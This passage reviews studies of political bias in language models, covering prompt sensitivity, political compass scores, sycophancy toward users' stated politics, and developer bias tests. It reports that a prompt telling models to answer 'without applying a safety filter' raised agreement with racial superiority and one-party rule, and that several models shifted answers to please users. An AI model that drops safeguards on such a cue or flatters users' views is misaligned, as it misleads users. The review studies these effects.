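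On the statements that passed, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. The researchers found the same pattern when they analysed agreement and disagreement separately, so it was not just a habit of giving one answer or the other. But the lean varied by topic. The medium-sized and large models supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. Most of them also supported law and order, usually a right-wing position, and generally took no clear stance on migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview, and that the left lean can be reliably claimed only for models with at least 20 billion parameters, which in their study means GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2.

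This is good evidence that a model leans left on the statements where it has a stable stance. But it doesn't cover the statements that the tests filtered out, so it doesn't show that the model as a whole is left-wing.

Two later studies found similar results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on parliamentary motions. Rewording the prompt changed some individual votes, especially in smaller models, but the overall ideological pattern stayed the same under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* had models answer the PCT as thousands of invented people. For three models with 70 billion parameters or more, rewording moved the average position by 0.3 to 0.9 points, and reordering the options moved it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Larger models shifted less than most smaller ones when the options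 were reordered, but not consistently when the wording changed. All of them remained mainly left-libertarian.

Answers on single issues are less stable. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues with five prompting strategies, and the stance stayed the same in 118 of 216 cases. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral on 19. Changing the language of the prompt was the most effective way to change a stance.

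Another argument for a stable direction is the number of papers that report a left lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that this research has shortcomings but argues that so many papers show the lean exists. The number alone isn't convincing, because many of the early studies tested the same few models and forced them to choose in much the same way. The tests that Ceron and colleagues ran are stronger evidence, because a lean caused only by the wording or the order of the labels should have failed them.

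### Newer models and 300 prompts

Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Debevc and colleagues' study, published in September 2026, covers eight newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. For each model they drew 300 combinations of language, introductory text, instruction, answer labels and option order, spread evenly over the choices for each factor. They used 14 languages and repeated everything at three levels of numerical precision. They calculated the expected coordinates from the probabilities of the four options instead of recording a single answer.

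The larger models were again mostly left-libertarian on average. Language was one of the strongest influences, often moving the coordinates by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move the scores about as much as French or German, so the effect didn't simply depend on how widely a language is used. The wording of the instruction, the answer labels and the order of the options also mattered, while numerical precision had the smallest effect. These shifts are much smaller than the three points Röttger and colleagues found, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The three points are the distance between the two most extreme of ten results, whereas Debevc and colleagues report the typical effect of one factor.

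One introductory text, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect. When the models wrote out an answer before choosing, it moved all of them towards the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. The propositions on which agreement rose most included those about racial superiority, the advantages of a one-party state, and astrology. The result also supports Törnberg and Schimmel's view that agreeing with the PCT's social propositions mostly counts as authoritarian.

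Debevc and colleagues also tested, in English only, having models write a free-text answer before choosing an option. Average scores were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than when models chose directly, though both differences could be due to chance. When the Qwen models also reasoned at length before answering, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. This comparison rests on only 12 matching prompts per model.

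A larger comparison of the Qwen models with and without the reasoning mode found a smaller leftward shift of 0.33 points. With reasoning, the social scores varied about half as much from prompt to prompt. The two modes used different temperatures and length limits, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the economic shift is in the opposite direction from the one Röttger and colleagues found, so free text doesn't simply correct a left-wing bias in multiple-choice answers.

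These experiments also show that a model can score near the centre without giving moderate answers. Gemma 3 1B, whose answers did not depend on the propositions, chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on nearly 80% of them, but it scored near zero on both axes because answers in opposite directions cancelled out.

A model can also move closer to the centre by keeping mostly the same positions but expressing them less strongly. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, the share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21% on economic propositions and from 57% to 26% on social ones. The share of left-wing answers fell only from 71% to 64%, and the share of libertarian answers stayed at about 70%.

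## Do survey scores predict what users get?

People who chat with a model often reveal their politics, either directly or through the words they choose, but the default prompt contains no such information. If this information changes the model's answers, a score from the default prompt may not describe the answers those people get.

### When the asker states their politics

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on the PCT, a 25-question Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion polls. They then repeated the PCT, the quiz and the 500 most partisan poll questions, adding a sentence about who was asking. They collected 30,990 responses in total.

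With the default prompt, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 partisan questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to 14–43%, and every model except GPT-4o moved right of centre on the PCT. When the user was instead presented as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%.

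Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default answers are partly sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On this view, a model answers a bare survey question as if it came from a researcher who likes left-wing answers. When the models were prompted to describe the likely asker, 94% of their descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When prompted to pick the option the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions, they chose the Democrat-coded one 75% of the time and the Republican-coded one 11%.

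This evidence has two problems. First, the models rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and it would be odd for someone almost exactly in the middle to want the Democrats' answer three times out of four. Second, the models may have named the answer they would have given anyway.

The other problem comes from a small follow-up in which the asker was an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework. The distance from Democrats' answers grew by only 0.03 for the retiree and 0.04 for the ordinary American, and it fell slightly for the student, compared with growth of 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the left lean were mainly meant to suit an academic, it should have shrunk a good deal when a retiree was asking.

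### Other explanations for the shift

The progressive asker may have made little difference because the models had little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one, measured by distance from the two parties' answers. But the leftward shift was only 0.010 and disappeared when they averaged four runs, so the ratio isn't very informative. A model that gives a single answer also can't exactly match a divided group, which limits how close it can get to Democrats' answers.

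When we count questions, the two shifts are about equal relative to how far the share could move in each direction. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, the progressive asker raised the share of Democrat-leaning answers from 73.5% to 89%, or 58% of the way to 100%. The conservative asker lowered it from 73.5% to 28.5%, or 61% of the way to zero. We would therefore expect the lopsided result if the models already leaned left for any reason, whether or not they imagined an auditor.

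Alternatively, the models may have taken the cue as an instruction, misreading "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like one. This probably explains some of the shift, but not all of it. The answers also moved right, though less far, when the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and that prompt contained nothing resembling an instruction.

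In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they put a short biography of the user before an unchanged survey question. In the eight models with enough usable answers, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education mattered much less.

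Törnberg and Schimmel also argue from a correlation. The models that were furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80), whereas they would expect a model with firm left-wing views to resist. But the default score enters both quantities. Let B be how far left a model is by default and C how far left it is with the conservative asker, so that the shift is B − C. If B and C are unrelated and vary equally across models, then:

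correlation between B and (B − C) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

So we'd expect a correlation of about 0.71 even if a model's default score were unrelated to its score with the conservative asker. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

Comparing B with C directly is better. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models closest to Democrats by default tended to be furthest from them with the conservative asker (r = −0.55). That fits accommodation, but with six models the correlation could easily be chance.

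There is good evidence that models adjust their survey answers to a user's stated politics, but much weaker evidence that their default left lean is such an adjustment.

### Loaded words and premises

Users can also signal their politics without mentioning them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, with multiple-choice and free-text answers.

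Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since contested terms are rarely exact synonyms.

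Reversals were less common in free text than in multiple choice. The rate was 9.8% compared with 24.0% for the open-weight models, and 1.2% compared with 7.3% for the closed models. The free-text rate for the open-weight models is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model classified the answers.

Political premises had a larger effect on free text. One version of a question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, and the other might mention contributions to economic growth. Switching versions moved free-text answers by 0.70 to 2.21 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model. Part of this shift may come from the model discussing what the user brought up rather than changing its position.

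In the same study, the open-weight models' multiple-choice and free-text scores had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side 70.6% of the time. Unrelated scores would fall on the same side about half the time, and more often if both sets mostly fell on the same side. So a model's multiple-choice answers help predict what it will write, but not very reliably.

### Questionnaires and replies to everyday queries

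Those free-text prompts were still questions about political positions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their replies to everyday queries, such as requests for advice. It covers values and personality, not politics, but it tests the same assumption that a questionnaire shows how a model will respond in use.

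The researchers gave eight open models two questionnaires that rank ten values, such as power and hedonism. They also took 104 real queries, each with five prewritten replies that 681 people had rated for the values they expressed. They calculated the probability that each model assigned to each reply, then ranked each model's values by how strongly it favoured the replies that expressed them.

The rankings from the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.31 and 0.28 with the ranking from the replies. The correlations with the replies varied widely between models. They were 0.72 and 0.64 for one version of Qwen 2.5, but slightly negative for one version of Qwen 3. For personality questionnaires, the correlations were lower overall, at 0.26 and 0.11.

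The replies did have some connection to what the questionnaires measure. The human raters' questionnaire profiles helped predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking.

Song and colleagues think models do well on questionnaires partly because it's obvious what the items measure. When the researchers reworded the items to make this less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. Many PCT propositions are just as transparent, so rewording them could have the same effect, although this study didn't test it.

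One limitation is that the models did not write the replies, though the preset replies were not especially unnatural for them. When the researchers mixed the five preset replies to a query with ten that the model had written, the most probable preset reply was typically the fourth most probable of the 15.

### Testing the texts that people ask for

Röttger's 2024 paper on the PCT recommended testing models in the ways people use them. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues did this for writing assistance in *IssueBench* (2025). They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million opening prompts in real conversations. They then combined every template with neutral, positive and negative versions of every issue to produce 2.49 million prompts.

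They tested eight models on a subset of these in November 2024, and another model classified the stance of each text. On neutral prompts, each model took one stance in at least half its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues. It was consistently neutral on 69 of them, including the ethics of abortion, and took a side on the other 111. Hardly anyone disagrees about some of those, such as domestic violence, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions.

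For 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the texts with the views of American voters on iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. They scored both on the same scale:

position = share in favour − share against

The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on all but three of these issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

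As with the alignment score, a model that always wrote neutral texts would look closest to whichever party was more evenly divided. On the death penalty, that would be the Democrats, at −0.04. But the models scored around −0.5, so they were not neutral and opposed the death penalty more than Democrats did. They also supported same-sex marriage in nearly all their texts, while Republicans on the website leaned against it.

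IssueBench is therefore fairly good evidence that the left lean in surveys carries over to at least one common use. But the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole, and the models are now two years old. The lean is also mostly a default that prompts can override. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour on 167 of the 212 issues when asked to, and against on 197 when asked for that side.

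In a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discussed contentious topics (described in Harrison, 2025).

A survey can predict which way a model's texts lean without predicting how strongly. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, using 15 questionnaires and 1,000 neutral IssueBench prompts. All the models gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers on the questionnaires, but far fewer of the texts they wrote in response to the prompts endorsed authoritarian views. This may be partly because writing requests give models fewer chances to express such views, although the gap did not consistently shrink when the researchers selected more sensitive prompts.

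Other uses may not follow the left–right pattern. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured the probability that models assign to texts from different parties. Texts from social democratic parties got the highest probability and those from nationalist parties the lowest, but far-left texts also got a lower probability than social democratic ones. The models tended to translate a party's speeches better when they assigned its texts a higher probability. A single score for how left-wing a model is would not predict these differences between parties.

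### When the template is the leading question

Realistic prompts also have wording problems. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared templates like those in IssueBench with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real prompts as examples. The prompts covered immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts, and included requests for information and opinions as well as texts. Three human judges found the Claude-written prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templated prompts less realistic.

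Chalkidis gave GPT 5.4 mini both kinds of prompt and scored its answers from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. On prompts meant to be neutral, the average score for a topic and task was 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 points with the Claude-written prompts. The largest gaps were on climate change and Ukraine. When asked for information about climate change, the model gave answers that leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 points with the Claude-written prompts. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern.

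The cause seems to be the phrase that fills the gap in the template. It is hard to keep neutral because it has to name the topic and fit grammatically into every template. For example, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" implies that some response is needed, and "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" already sounds critical of Russia.

Chalkidis wrote these phrases for the new study, so the results don't show how far off IssueBench's own figures are. But some of IssueBench's phrases could have the same problem, such as "the reduction of carbon emissions", which suggests that emissions should fall. IssueBench also covers only writing assistance, which accounted for about a sixth of the 1,313 real prompts that Chalkidis collected on the six topics, though those prompts aren't representative of what people ask.

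The 0.07 figure may not be right either. One model wrote all the prompts, and an average near zero can hide one-sided answers that cancel out. Still, the gap between the two methods shows that researchers need to test different wordings even when they use realistic tasks.

The Claude-written prompts also produced a different kind of sycophancy from the one Törnberg and Schimmel found. GPT 5.4 mini's answers moved by 0.78 to 0.92 points towards users who favoured more immigration when they asked for information or opinions, but stayed close to neutral for users who wanted less. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues likewise found that wording associated with the broadly liberal side moved answers by 0.74 points, compared with 0.23 for wording from the other side.

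Different starting points may explain part of the contrast. In Törnberg and Schimmel's survey, the default answers were already well to the left, so they had more room to move right than left, whereas GPT 5.4 mini's default answers on immigration were neutral. But that doesn't explain why the model hardly moved towards users who wanted less immigration. Which users a model accommodates seems to depend on the model, the topic and the task, so a survey with a conservative asker can't establish what conservative users get in conversation.

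### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both use open-ended prompts in their published tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for covering only a narrow part of everyday use. OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair on the same topic from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether both prompts get equally helpful replies, whether the replies acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses.

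Neither test places a model on a left–right scale. On the measure of equal treatment, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. A model could score well by arguing equally well for both sides on request and still favour one side when the user hasn't asked for either. OpenAI did find that strongly worded liberal prompts pulled its models further from objectivity than strongly worded conservative ones.

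OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because the total includes responses on nonpolitical topics such as cooking and code.

Both companies wrote their own criteria and used their own models as the main graders. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude 92% of the time on whether a pair of replies showed equal treatment. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.
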